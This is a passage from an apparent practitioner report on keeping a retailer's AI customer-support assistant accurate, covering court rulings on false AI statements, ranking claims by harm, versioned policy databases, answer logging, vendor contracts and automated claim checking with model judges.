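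The Frankfurt Regional Court's decision of September 2025 does not fit well with Berlin's side, although Google won there too. A group of doctors sued under competition law over an AI overview about penis enlargement surgery. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that they sued because fewer people were clicking through to their websites. They lost because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. But the judges thought it entirely possible that an objectively false overview could be unlawful.

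*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) groups the Frankfurt, Munich and Hamm rulings with a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication, and calls the pattern "convergence". The paper omits the Berlin ruling, which makes that word too strong for search engines, but it is about right for a retailer's assistant. The Berlin argument depends on users understanding that they are reading a summary of other people's websites, and a customer who asks a shop about its own return period isn't thinking of other websites.

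### Defamation suits in the United States

American claimants have sued Google for defamation over false statements about individuals. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence and, in one case, that he had murdered three women. One overview attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, but he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, dates the first false statements to May 2025 and the latest to late September 2026. He says he had told Google about the false statements long before the latest ones appeared.

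In July 2026 Google also failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Both rulings only allow the claims to proceed, and neither man has yet proved his case. The rulings are evidence that such disputes bring legal costs even before a verdict. If Keene is right, they also show how long a false statement about a person can persist after a complaint.

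### Ranking claims by what they can do

Ranking statements only by the risk of a lawsuit would be a mistake, because it would overlook small losses to many customers. Moffatt spent three months corresponding with the airline and then waited another year for a decision on $812. Most people who lose the price of a pair of boots will not do that, so such losses hardly appear in the case law. If the invented retailer misinforms 100 customers a week, it misinforms 5,200 a year, and possibly none of them will sue.

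Three properties of a false statement are a better basis:

- **Harm:** what somebody loses if a person believes the statement and acts on it.
- **Reliance:** how likely people are to act on it without checking elsewhere.
- **Reversibility:** whether the operator can put things right afterwards, for example by paying.

The table applies them to five kinds of claim, with the most serious first. The examples are invented.

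| Kind of claim | Example of a false claim | Harm | Reliance | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, safety or legal advice | "These gloves contain no latex" | Injury, or loss of a legal right | High, because the customer lacks the expertise to judge | Low |
| Damaging claims about a named person or business | "That seller has a record of fraud" | Lost reputation and trade | High, and the person named may never see the claim | Low, because the operator may not know who read it |
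| Prices and contract terms | "You have 60 days to return them" | Usually up to the price of the purchase | High, because the shop sets the terms | High, if the operator finds the error and pays |
| Facts about a customer's account | "Your refund went out on Monday" | Delay, or sometimes a missed deadline | High, because only the operator has the records | High until a deadline passes |
| General information | "The branch opens at nine" | A wasted trip | Moderate | Low, but little is at stake |

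Customers rely on the statements in the first four rows about equally, because they expect a company's assistant to know the answers. The order of these rows therefore depends mostly on how much harm a false statement could do and whether that harm could be reversed. Contract terms come third, even though Moffatt, the case most like a retailer's daily business, was about one. They rank below statements that could cause an allergic reaction because Air Canada could have repaired the whole loss with a refund, and money can't undo a physical injury.

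Whether to check prices and terms before account facts is debatable. Customers often notice account errors, since someone whose refund does not arrive will ask again. They may not discover an error about terms until after they have bought something, and the model can repeat the same misreading in hundreds of conversations. A bank might reasonably check account facts first, because a customer falsely told that her payment dispute has been registered could lose her right to the money.

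The kind of claim an answer makes depends on what it asserts, whatever the customer asked about. Suppose a customer's boots fall apart in the third month and the assistant replies that the 30-day return period has expired. The returns page does set that limit, but only for goods that customers have changed their minds about. Faulty goods usually come under separate legal rights. The customer will probably take the answer to mean that she has no such rights, so the retailer should treat it as legal advice, even though it looks like a contract term. When an answer contains several claims, the retailer should handle it according to the most serious one.

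What counts as a failure should also vary with the type of claim. An operator may decide to let through an unsupported claim about opening hours, since many such claims are true and little depends on them. It should not let through unsupported, damaging claims about named people, because in the Munich case Google had to prove the truth of claims it could not support. Opinions need the same caution, since the court classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion and still prohibited it because it rested on a connection that did not exist.

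A check on statements about contract terms also has to look for missing information. Rivers's standard was that a company's statements be "accurate and not misleading". "You can return it within 30 days" is accurate, but it misleads a customer who bought the item in a sale if the shop does not take sale items back.

### What the retailer should check first

Suppose the retailer's 100,000 weekly answers divide as follows (all figures are invented). About 300 touch on health, safety or legal rights, and 50 criticize a named person or another business. About 25,000 state a price or a term, 45,000 report on an order or account, and the remaining 29,650 are general.

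A rough estimate of the money at stake is enough to set priorities among the everyday kinds of statement. The estimate is the number of false answers multiplied by the share of customers who act on them and by the average loss. If 100 answers a week misstate the return period, a fifth of the customers who receive them act on them, and each stands to lose €120, the amount at stake is €2,400 a week, or €24 per false answer. If 300 answers a week give the wrong opening hours, a fifth of the customers who receive them make the trip, and each wastes €4, the amount is €240 a week, or 80 cents per false answer. Catching a false return period is therefore worth thirty times as much as catching a false opening time, even though false opening times are three times as common.

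This sum is a poor guide for the gloves. Perhaps two answers a month are wrong about latex, and most people who read them have no allergy, so the average loss is tiny. But one customer could still end up in hospital. The OCC's framework for banks also allows for rare but harmful events. The retailer should therefore use severity alone to decide on the top two rows, and use the estimate only for the other three.

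Checking every serious claim is inexpensive because there are few of them. At a minute each, a person could read all 350 in about six hours a week. The retailer could also stop its assistant from discussing other businesses and have it pass questions about allergies to staff. Finding these answers among 100,000 is harder. Searching for words such as "allergy", "latex" and "fraud" will miss some of them, so staff should also read a sample of the answers that the search did not pick out.

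Most of the work of building checks then goes into prices and terms. Nearly all of those 25,000 answers depend on a few pages and a price list, so they are the easiest large group to check automatically. Account facts come next, because checking them requires a connection to the order records. For general information, checking an occasional sample is enough.

The retailer should check answers about the return period before those about other terms. Customers ask about it constantly, so wrong answers are foreseeable. The period has also just changed, so the model may keep giving the old figure of 60 days. The first batch of checks should also cover the exception for earlier orders, because a checker that applies only the 30-day rule would flag correct answers to customers who still have 60 days.

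## Preparing the verified source, the record of answers and the division of duties

To check answers about the return period, the hypothetical retailer needs a reference that is correct for the customer's order on the day she asks. The returns page is a poor reference because staff wrote it for people, who can usually work out from two paragraphs which rule covers their boots. Programs do this less reliably. The retailer should keep the facts behind the page in a small database and write the page from that.

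### An entry for each fact

The table shows two entries for the return period, with invented details.

| Field | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Period for change-of-mind returns | 60 days from the order date | 30 days from the order date |
| Applies to | Orders up to 30 September 2026 | Orders from 1 October 2026 |
| Last day anyone can use it | 29 November 2026 | None yet; review by 1 April 2027 |
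| Excludes | Sale items | Sale items |
| Owner | Head of returns | Head of returns |
| Approved by | Company lawyer | Company lawyer |

Throughout October and November both entries are correct, and the order date determines which applies to a customer. Labelling one "current" and the other "old" would therefore mislead somebody. From 30 November the retailer can remove the assistant's access to version 6, but should keep a copy for staff who investigate old answers. Separate fields also make checking easier, because a program can compare the number in an answer with the number in the database without interpreting a sentence.

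A fact with no named owner can expire without anyone noticing. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) specifies document stores in which every document has a responsible person and the assistant can use only published versions. It also includes a rule that authors cannot approve their own versions, but the rule is off by default, and an approver can still approve a mistake.

Sulpovar, who works for a software vendor, and his colleagues tested the design on 30 questions with outdated versions in the store. It passed 97% of them, compared with 90 to 93% for ordinary keyword search, a difference of one or two answers. A better reason to name an owner and an approver is that someone is then accountable for the 30 days.

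### What outdated documents do to a model

Dating every document and letting the model decide which to believe is not enough. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions on medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. For each question that a model answered correctly without documents, they supplied one genuine but outdated document. Under a neutral heading, these documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

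A support assistant's standing instruction to rely on the supplied passages probably makes an outdated document more harmful in the same way. The retailer is worse off than these tests suggest, because the model's training data may never have included the correct return period.

For 50 of the questions, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which they asked. The models' answers changed little. Once the text stated when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less. The end date therefore belongs in the passage itself, for example "for orders up to 30 September 2026", because a note such as "last updated in March" at the foot of the page is of little use.

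Old copies also do damage even when the search program ranks the right passage first. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested 892 facts that change over time, such as which team a player belongs to. Similarity search can't prefer the current version, since every version matches the name in the question. Murshed compared a store that kept everything with one that had a retention rule. Both returned the same top result for every test question, yet when no dates were shown, the accuracy of two models that read the results differed between the two stores by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points. An operator that tests only whether the right passage comes first would miss this difference.

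Labelling a document "withdrawn" has no effect unless the search program reads the label. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, argues that a system has to check whether a record is still valid when it reads the record.

### When documents disagree

The retailer may also mention its return period in a list of common questions, a gift-card leaflet and a blog post, and these may disagree. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks each new document for contradictions. A language model compares the new passages with similar ones already in the store, and a person resolves any conflict. The system checks again when it retrieves passages for a question, and attaches a warning if they disagree. For a few dozen pages, resolving conflicts when documents are added takes little work, and the model then doesn't have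 to choose between contradictory passages.

Ranking sources by authority, with the database first, then the returns page, then everything else, is safer than ranking them by date, because last week's blog post may repeat the old 60-day period. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking search results partly by date reduced the harm from outdated documents by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and that wrong dates could favour the outdated version. If two database entries contradict each other for the same order, the assistant should state no period and pass the customer to a person until the owner has decided.

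The checker needs the same rule. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore* that existing measures may count a claim as supported if any one document supports it. A false answer of 60 days would then pass if one forgotten leaflet supported it. The *ConflictScore* method instead compares each claim with each document separately and reports a conflict when one document supports the claim and another contradicts it. On 2,293 test cases, it found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. The checker's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) include a separate verdict for conflicting documents, so that five copies of an old leaflet can't override one correct page.

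### A register with gaps can be worse than none

An operator might also give its checker a register of which documents have replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, whose publisher records every replacement. They wrote 48 answers that each cited a replaced standard and asked four language models, acting as judges, to find the fault. Given the correct register, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the faults, while a simple database lookup would have caught all 48.

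The researchers then deleted half of the replacements, so that the register listed 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught. The judges could read extracts from both the old and the new standard in every case.

| Model judge | No register | Register with gaps | Same register, with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
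| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the faulty register, all four judges did worse than with no register, and they usually passed the bad answers without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, still left them missing bad answers they had caught without the register. With the warning, three of the judges caught these answers again, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 sound answers that cited a standard which a later one had amended but not replaced, up from none without the warning. The judges seem to have gone back to ignoring the register rather than weighing it against the texts.

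This was one collection of documents, and newer models may do better. Still, the retailer can easily avoid the problem by keeping a complete register of its few dozen pages, having an ordinary program look up which version applies, and using a model judge only to compare the answer with that version.

### What to record for each answer

When a customer complains, staff need to reconstruct what happened. The table lists what the retailer should keep for every answer.

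| Record | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|
| Time, question and earlier messages | Whether the customer introduced the error herself |
| Order date, where it matters | Which version of the rule covered her |
| Retrieved passages and their versions | What the model had to work from |
| Model version, settings and version of the standing instructions | Whether errors began after a change |
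| The answer as the customer saw it | What the retailer told her |
| Checker's verdict, its version and the source version it used | Whether the checker missed the error |
| Action taken: sent, changed, blocked or handed off | Whether a flagged answer went out anyway |

The retailer also needs a log of changes to the system. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recommend keeping versions of instructions and search indexes, and recording the time of each change and the person responsible. They imagine a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later, and the evidence of what was running at the time is scattered across configuration files, logs and email threads. They also want entries that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, which would help an operator that has to rely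 on its own log in a dispute.

Suppose the invented retailer's assistant told a customer on 20 October that she had 60 days. Staff should check her order date first, because the answer was right if she ordered in September but false if she ordered on 5 October, which gave her only 30 days.

The passages then show why the answer was wrong, though the customer may have read the same sentence in all three of the following cases. If the model received a copy of the returns page from September, the document was stale, and staff should delete the copy and search the records for every other answer since 1 October that drew on it. If the model received the new page, with 30 days for her order, it misread a correct source. If it received only passages about boots and postage, the search failed.

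The checker's entry helps narrow down the cause of the error further. If the checker passed the answer after comparing it with the September page, it had a bad reference, but if it had read the new page, the mistake was its own.

Asking the assistant the same question again can't replace a record of its answers, because it may retrieve different documents the second time. When Sulpovar and colleagues repeated 50 queries on an unchanged collection of 1,060 documents, a common type of similarity search returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries.

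### Keeping records without keeping everything

The record used to trace errors also contains customers' private details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but sets no number of days. Thirty days would be too short here, because a customer who believes she has 60 days may not complain until they have passed. In Moffatt's case, about three months passed between his reading the chatbot's words and an Air Canada employee admitting that they were misleading.

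One solution is to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The retailer might delete conversations after six months but keep the document versions, the claim ("return period: 60 days"), the verdict and the action for two years. These periods are only examples, and a lawyer should set the real ones.

Software can remove names, addresses and card numbers before storage. It is worse at recognising sensitive details that have no fixed form, such as a customer's account of why an operation left her unable to wear the boots. Rao and colleagues cite research in which detectors of personal information mostly missed such content in chatbot conversations. Redaction can also remove too much. Without the order date, nobody can tell whether 60 days was correct, so the retailer should keep the date and replace the order number with a code. Access to the redacted record still needs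 limits, because Rao and colleagues also report that times and details of activity can identify a person.

The retailer could further reduce the amount of private text it holds by keeping full conversations only when the checker raised a flag, the subject was serious, or the conversation was part of a random sample. Staff may then be unable to explain a false answer in any other conversation, because they would no longer have the customer's words.

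Clio, an aggregate analysis tool from the AI developer Anthropic, reports patterns across many conversations. The Clio paper describes a trade-off between privacy and detail. The retailer might learn from such a tool that questions about returns doubled in October, but staff could not use it to find out which customers read "60 days", so they would not know whom to write to.

### Who can see what

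Three companies may share responsibility for one answer: the developer of the model, the vendor of the assistant software, and the operator. Each usually sees only part of what happened.

| Company | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text sent to the model and its reply, while its terms allow storage; changes to the model | The customer's order, or whether the answer was true |
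| Software vendor | Conversations, instructions, retrieved passages, model version | Changes inside the model; complaints made elsewhere |
| Operator | Its documents, orders and complaints; whatever the vendor's product displays | Often the retrieved passages, instructions and model version |

An operator can't rely on the developer's logs to fill gaps in its own records. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse of its models, and these may include prompts and responses. Some features store data until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention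 from business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because some attacks become visible only across several requests. The choice of model therefore affects what a retailer can truthfully promise in its privacy notice.

### What the contract has to settle

Notice of changes comes first, because developers retire models regularly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the judges in Shah and colleagues' test, announcing on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. Requests to the model will fail after that date. Cloud companies may set their own dates. Microsoft schedules retirement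 18 months after launch and reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice in an emergency.

A developer sends model retirement notices to its own customers, not to retailers that subscribe to a vendor's product. The retailer's contract should require the vendor to pass on these notices and to announce its own changes to the model, instructions or search settings, early enough for the retailer to repeat its tests. The developer's notices don't cover changes to instructions, which can alter answers as much as a new model can.

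The contract must be equally specific about access to logs. If it promises only "reasonable cooperation", the retailer may receive only a monthly chart. The retailer should be able to obtain the full record of any answer, including passages and versions, within a few working days of asking, for as long as customers can bring claims. The contract must also state how long each company keeps conversations and who deletes them.

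The vendor and the retailer should tell each other about incidents. If the vendor discovers that its search index served old pages for a week, it should tell the retailer promptly and list the affected conversations. The retailer should report false answers that it traces to the vendor's software. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked when companies should report problems up or down the supply chain, and complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents. A reporting deadline in the contract gives them some incentive.

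None of this makes the customer responsible. The court in Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct, so a contract with a vendor mainly settles who bears the cost afterwards. If a vendor refuses access to its logs, the retailer can still store questions and answers as they pass through its own website. Those records would show the promise of 60 days, but not whether the retailer should correct a document or look for a fault in the model.

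## Checking an answer against documents

The usual way to check an answer is to split it into claims, find the passages in the verified source that are relevant to each claim, and judge whether they support the claim. A claim that passes agrees with the retailer's documents, but it is true only if those documents are right.

### One answer, step by step

A customer of the hypothetical retailer ordered headphones on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later she writes that she doesn't like the sound and wants to send them back. The assistant replies, "You can return the headphones within 60 days and we refund the shipping." The policy for her order allows returns within 30 days, and the retailer refunds shipping only if the goods are faulty.

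The checking program first splits the reply in two, because one half could be right and the other wrong. Mixed sentences like this are common. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in short biographies written by ChatGPT combined facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

Each half then has to make sense without the rest of the conversation. "We refund the shipping" leaves out which goods are coming back and why, so the program adds these details from the customer's message and the order record. It then fetches the passage on each half's subject and compares the two.

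| In the reply | Made understandable alone | Policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return the headphones within 60 days" | A customer who ordered headphones on 5 October 2026 and has changed her mind can return them within 60 days of ordering | 30 days from the order date, for orders from 1 October 2026 | Contradicted |
| "we refund the shipping" | The retailer refunds the shipping when this customer returns working headphones that she does not like | Shipping refunded only for faulty goods | Contradicted |

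Both claims fail, so the reply fails. Both verdicts depended on the details the program added. The first promise would have been correct if the order had been from September, and the second, about shipping, would have been correct if the earpiece had been dead. If the customer had given no reason, the shipping promise should still fail, because the reply leaves out a condition in the policy.

A checker also needs a verdict for claims that the documents don't cover, such as "the money will reach you in five working days" when no page gives a time. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people mark sentences with labels that included supported, contradicted and not mentioned. Many checkers merge the last two into "unsupported", which makes it harder to tell whether the model misread a source, or the rule was missing or the search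 failed to find it.

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave an extra label to claims that might be true but weren't in the source, for example when a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source didn't mention payment. They still counted these claims as hallucinations because models often get such details wrong.

A verdict of "supported" requires a passage that backs the claim, not just one on the same subject. *VeriGraph* (2026) instructs its model judge to assess separately whether the evidence is relevant and whether it is sufficient. A page on how to print a returns label is relevant to the headphones but doesn't support any return period. Matching words can also mislead. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the source recommends 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer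 gave weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", which contradicts the source even though both numbers appear in it.

### Splitting without changing the meaning

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and it rarely makes things up when it does. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) includes a hand check of 410 claims split from 15 answers. One claim misstated its answer, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense.

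Splitters are more likely to leave something out. If a splitter drops "and we refund the shipping", that promise reaches the customer unchecked. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four splitting methods on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. With one method, VeriScore, 99% of the claims followed from the original text, but they covered only 56% of its checkable details. The researchers' own method, Claimify, covered 88%. All four methods ran on a version of GPT-4o, and newer models may drop less.

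Claimify also skips any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the context. This avoids verdicts based on a misreading, but the retailer should record those sentences as unchecked, not as passed.

Splitting an answer into claims can drop small words that change its meaning. The splitting instructions in *VeriGraph* include "remove purely rhetorical or hedging text", which is sensible for a data report but risky for a returns policy. If "we normally refund you within five days" becomes "we refund you within five days", the claim may fail the check even though the original statement was careful. Dropping "only" can let a false restriction pass. If the assistant writes "You can return only unopened headphones" when the policy accepts opened ones too, the claim without "only" is that customers can return unopened headphones, which the policy supports.

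One defence, used in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), is to make the splitter copy claims word for word so that it can't silently correct an error before the checker sees it. But a copied claim doesn't make sense alone if it contains an unexplained "it" or "we". Claimify adds the missing context in brackets, so a reviewer can see which words the assistant wrote and which the splitter inferred.

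A claim may make sense on its own and still be too vague to check. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, that resolving references doesn't specify the quantity, time interval or group of people a claim is about. "Customers can return headphones within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order or from delivery. For its common terms, the retailer can require the splitter to fill in the goods, the order date, the reason for the return and the day the period starts, and to report any it can't find.

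It is also unclear how finely to split an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California could be broken down until one of the claims is "California exists". *MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, found almost no benefit from splitting single sentences. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker rose from 75.3% to 75.6% when it judged each fact separately, and the cost doubled. But those sentences had two to four facts each. A whole answer is longer, and *Decomposed Entailment* argues that giving it one verdict lets correct text obscure a single error. The retailer could reasonably check each sentence, and split those that contain a price or a term so that staff know which promise was wrong.

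### How a good average hides a grave error

Min and colleagues turned the verdicts into a score, which is simple to calculate:

supported-claim score = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

The reply about the headphones scores 0 out of 2. A longer reply that made nine correct claims, about printing the label, finding a drop-off point and so on, but still promised 60 days would score 90%. So would a reply with ten claims whose only error was a branch's opening time, although that mistake would do the customer far less harm.

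Averaging over many answers makes false claims even harder to notice. If the invented retailer's 100,000 weekly answers each contain ten claims, 100 false return periods lower the week's average by one hundredth of a percentage point.

Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every claim carries equal weight, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly fit the assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates them. A retailer's policy can meet the last two if it is well maintained, but it can never meet the first, because some terms matter far more than others.

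The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Freelancers checked biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Min and colleagues then automated the check, and the best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores.

That last result means that the automatic check's totals were close to the human ones, not that it judged 98% of claims correctly. A checker that wrongly passes ten claims and wrongly fails ten others still reports the right total. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but a smaller model's totals were sometimes closer to the human ones because its mistakes cancelled out. Such a checker could be good enough to track a weekly average but not to decide whether a customer should see a particular answer.

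*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a stricter rule for combining verdicts, counting a text as supported only if every claim in it is supported. This rule catches the 60 days in the long reply, but it also lets the checker's mistakes accumulate. If a checker wrongly fails 3% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 26% of sound answers with ten claims (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

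The retailer can limit that by applying the strict rule only to the claims it ranked as serious and tracking the rest through the weekly average. The average helps show whether answers are getting worse, but it doesn't determine what happens to any one of them.

### Small trained checkers and general model judges

Researchers were training models to judge whether one text follows from another, a task called textual entailment, well before there were chatbots to check. MiniCheck adapted this task to the errors that language models make. For training examples, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, then built a document around each pair. Removing one sentence of the pair gave an almost identical document that no longer supported the fact. The model was trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 older ones.

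The best MiniCheck model had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On about 13,000 test cases, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims a checker flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Running the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Small checkers also need real errors to learn from, and RAGTruth supplied them. Niu and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 answers from six models that had received source passages, and two people marked the unsupported words in each answer. A Llama model trained on part of this collection was better than GPT-4-turbo at telling faulty answers from sound ones. GPT-4-turbo caught 98% of the faulty answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged were sound.

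A small checker's results may not carry over to a retailer's chats. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that detectors such as LettuceDetect do well on the type of data they were trained on and worse elsewhere. Artificial errors can also inflate their scores. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 99.6 out of 100 on a benchmark whose errors a model had planted on request, but 66 to 69 on benchmarks with errors that models had made naturally. F1 falls both when a checker misses errors and when it flags sound text. An operator should therefore ask a vendor whether the errors in its test occurred naturally.

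The alternative is a model judge, a general language model that is instructed to compare a claim with a passage and needs no special training. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 13 checkers on cases from 14 benchmarks. Adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved nearly every model. The best, OpenAI's o1, reached an F1 of 88.7, against 81.2 for a larger version of MiniCheck. *Distill and Align* still used that version of MiniCheck, pairing it with a splitter trained for the purpose, and averaged a balanced accuracy of 71% across six settings.

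A newer option is the decision model, which picks one of a few fixed verdicts and attaches a probability, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them with a general model, gpt-6-sol, on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. The table shows four of the six models. The cost per 100,000 answers is scaled up from the paper's figures and assumes texts of similar length.

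| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 100,000 answers | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | General model judge | 82.7% | $410 | 2.0 seconds |
| pplx | Decision model | 82.7% | $3 | 0.3 seconds |
| jev | Decision model | 82.5% | $8 | 0.3 seconds |
| gpt-6-luna | Decision model | 64.0% | $16 | 0.3 seconds |

The top two checkers are equally accurate but make opposite errors, since pplx missed 32% of the faulty answers while gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones. Some of those flags may be counted as wrong only because the labels are wrong. When Seo and colleagues rechecked 100 RAGTruth cases, they judged seven too ambiguous to have a right answer. The answers also come from 2023 models, and a current assistant may make subtler mistakes, so these figures are better for comparing checkers than for predicting how well one will work at a shop.

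Even the most expensive option costs far less than paying staff for the 1,670 hours it would take to read every answer. Delay matters more than cost if the customer is waiting. gpt-6-sol would take about 20 seconds to judge ten claims one after another, although the program can send them all at once. *RAGScope* (2026) describes a first screen that takes only milliseconds and picks out the answers that need a stronger judge.

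### Claims that need several passages or a sum

Suppose the assistant tells another customer that she can't return her headphones because she bought them in a sale. The order record shows the sale price and the policy excludes sale items, but neither document supports the claim by itself. MiniCheck compares a claim with one document at a time and counts it as supported if any single document supports it, so it would reject this correct answer. The program can avoid that by joining the two documents into one text before the comparison.

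Joining passages doesn't guarantee that the checker will combine them properly. On a benchmark of claims that draw on several Wikipedia passages, Seo and colleagues measured an F1 of 74.9 for MiniCheck and 85.3 for o1. On a second benchmark, of claims about tables, financial data and other complex material, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Adding 25,200 artificial examples that required several steps to the training data of the researchers' own small model raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on the first benchmark and from 58.5 to 66.0 on the second.

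Dates and amounts cause a related problem, because the correct figure may not appear in any document. If a customer ordered the headphones on 5 October and asks for the last day she can return them, the correct answer is 4 November. The policy contains only "30 days", so a checker that looks for matching text won't find the date. A model judge has to count the days correctly, which an ordinary program does more reliably.

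People can disagree about whether a rounded figure matches its source. Seo and colleagues found benchmark cases in which a document gave 1000.3 and the claim gave 1000, and classed them as ambiguous. The retailer should still treat "You have a month" as an error when the limit is 30 days, because a month from 5 October ends on 5 November, one day after the deadline.

### When the search misses the decisive passage

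A model judging an answer depends far more on having the right passage than on what it remembers from training. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, it accepted 82% of them without any documents and 48% with passages from Wikipedia. Human checkers had accepted 42.5%.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* that if a search fetches a plausible but wrong passage, the assistant and the judge may agree on a false claim. For the retailer, the risk is highest when the program searches with the words of the claim. A search for "return headphones within 60 days" favours any text that contains "60 days", such as a forgotten leaflet, over the page with the correct rule. Looking up the database entry by subject and order date avoids this.

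Searching the open web would make this worse. SAFE, a method Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks each claim against Google results. In the version Metropolitansky and Larson reproduced, a language model makes five queries, refining the query after reading each set of results, and keeps the top three results each time. This suits general knowledge, but old pages on other sites may still give a shop's return period as 60 days, and SAFE would then report support for a false claim.

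Răduță and colleagues, who work for a software vendor, recommend a second check that uses no language model. A program looks for the stated value in the source, near an expected label such as "Total:". If the value isn't there, the model probably invented it. The label matters because "60 days" might also appear in the retailer's policy as the length of a warranty. The idea is sound, but the researchers illustrate their system only with invented figures, so its benefit hasn't been measured.

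When the checker returns "not covered", staff can't tell whether the rule is missing or the search failed unless the checker records what it read. Kekatos and colleagues observe that automated fact-checkers generally don't record which document settled the question. The retailer should therefore log the deciding passage with each verdict or, for "not covered", the passages the checker examined.

### Links that do not contain the claim

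Many assistants add a link to each answer, but the link doesn't show that anyone has checked the answer against the page. Air Canada's chatbot linked its false statement about bereavement fares to the page with the correct rule. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's links didn't indicate accuracy in 2023. PerplexityAI gave a citation for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those that Wikipedia didn't support.

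A linked page may also support only part of a sentence. "You can return the headphones within 30 days and we refund the shipping" might link to a page that gives the 30-day limit but doesn't mention shipping. *Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing reports with sources, handles this by checking citations claim by claim.

The retailer should separately test whether the linked page supports the claim, rather than look for the page that supports it best. A claim may agree with the database while its link leads to a page about gift cards. The customer then has the right information, and staff need only correct the link. If the claim disagrees with the database, a working link makes the error worse because it gives the customer a reason to trust the claim.

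### Supported statements that mislead

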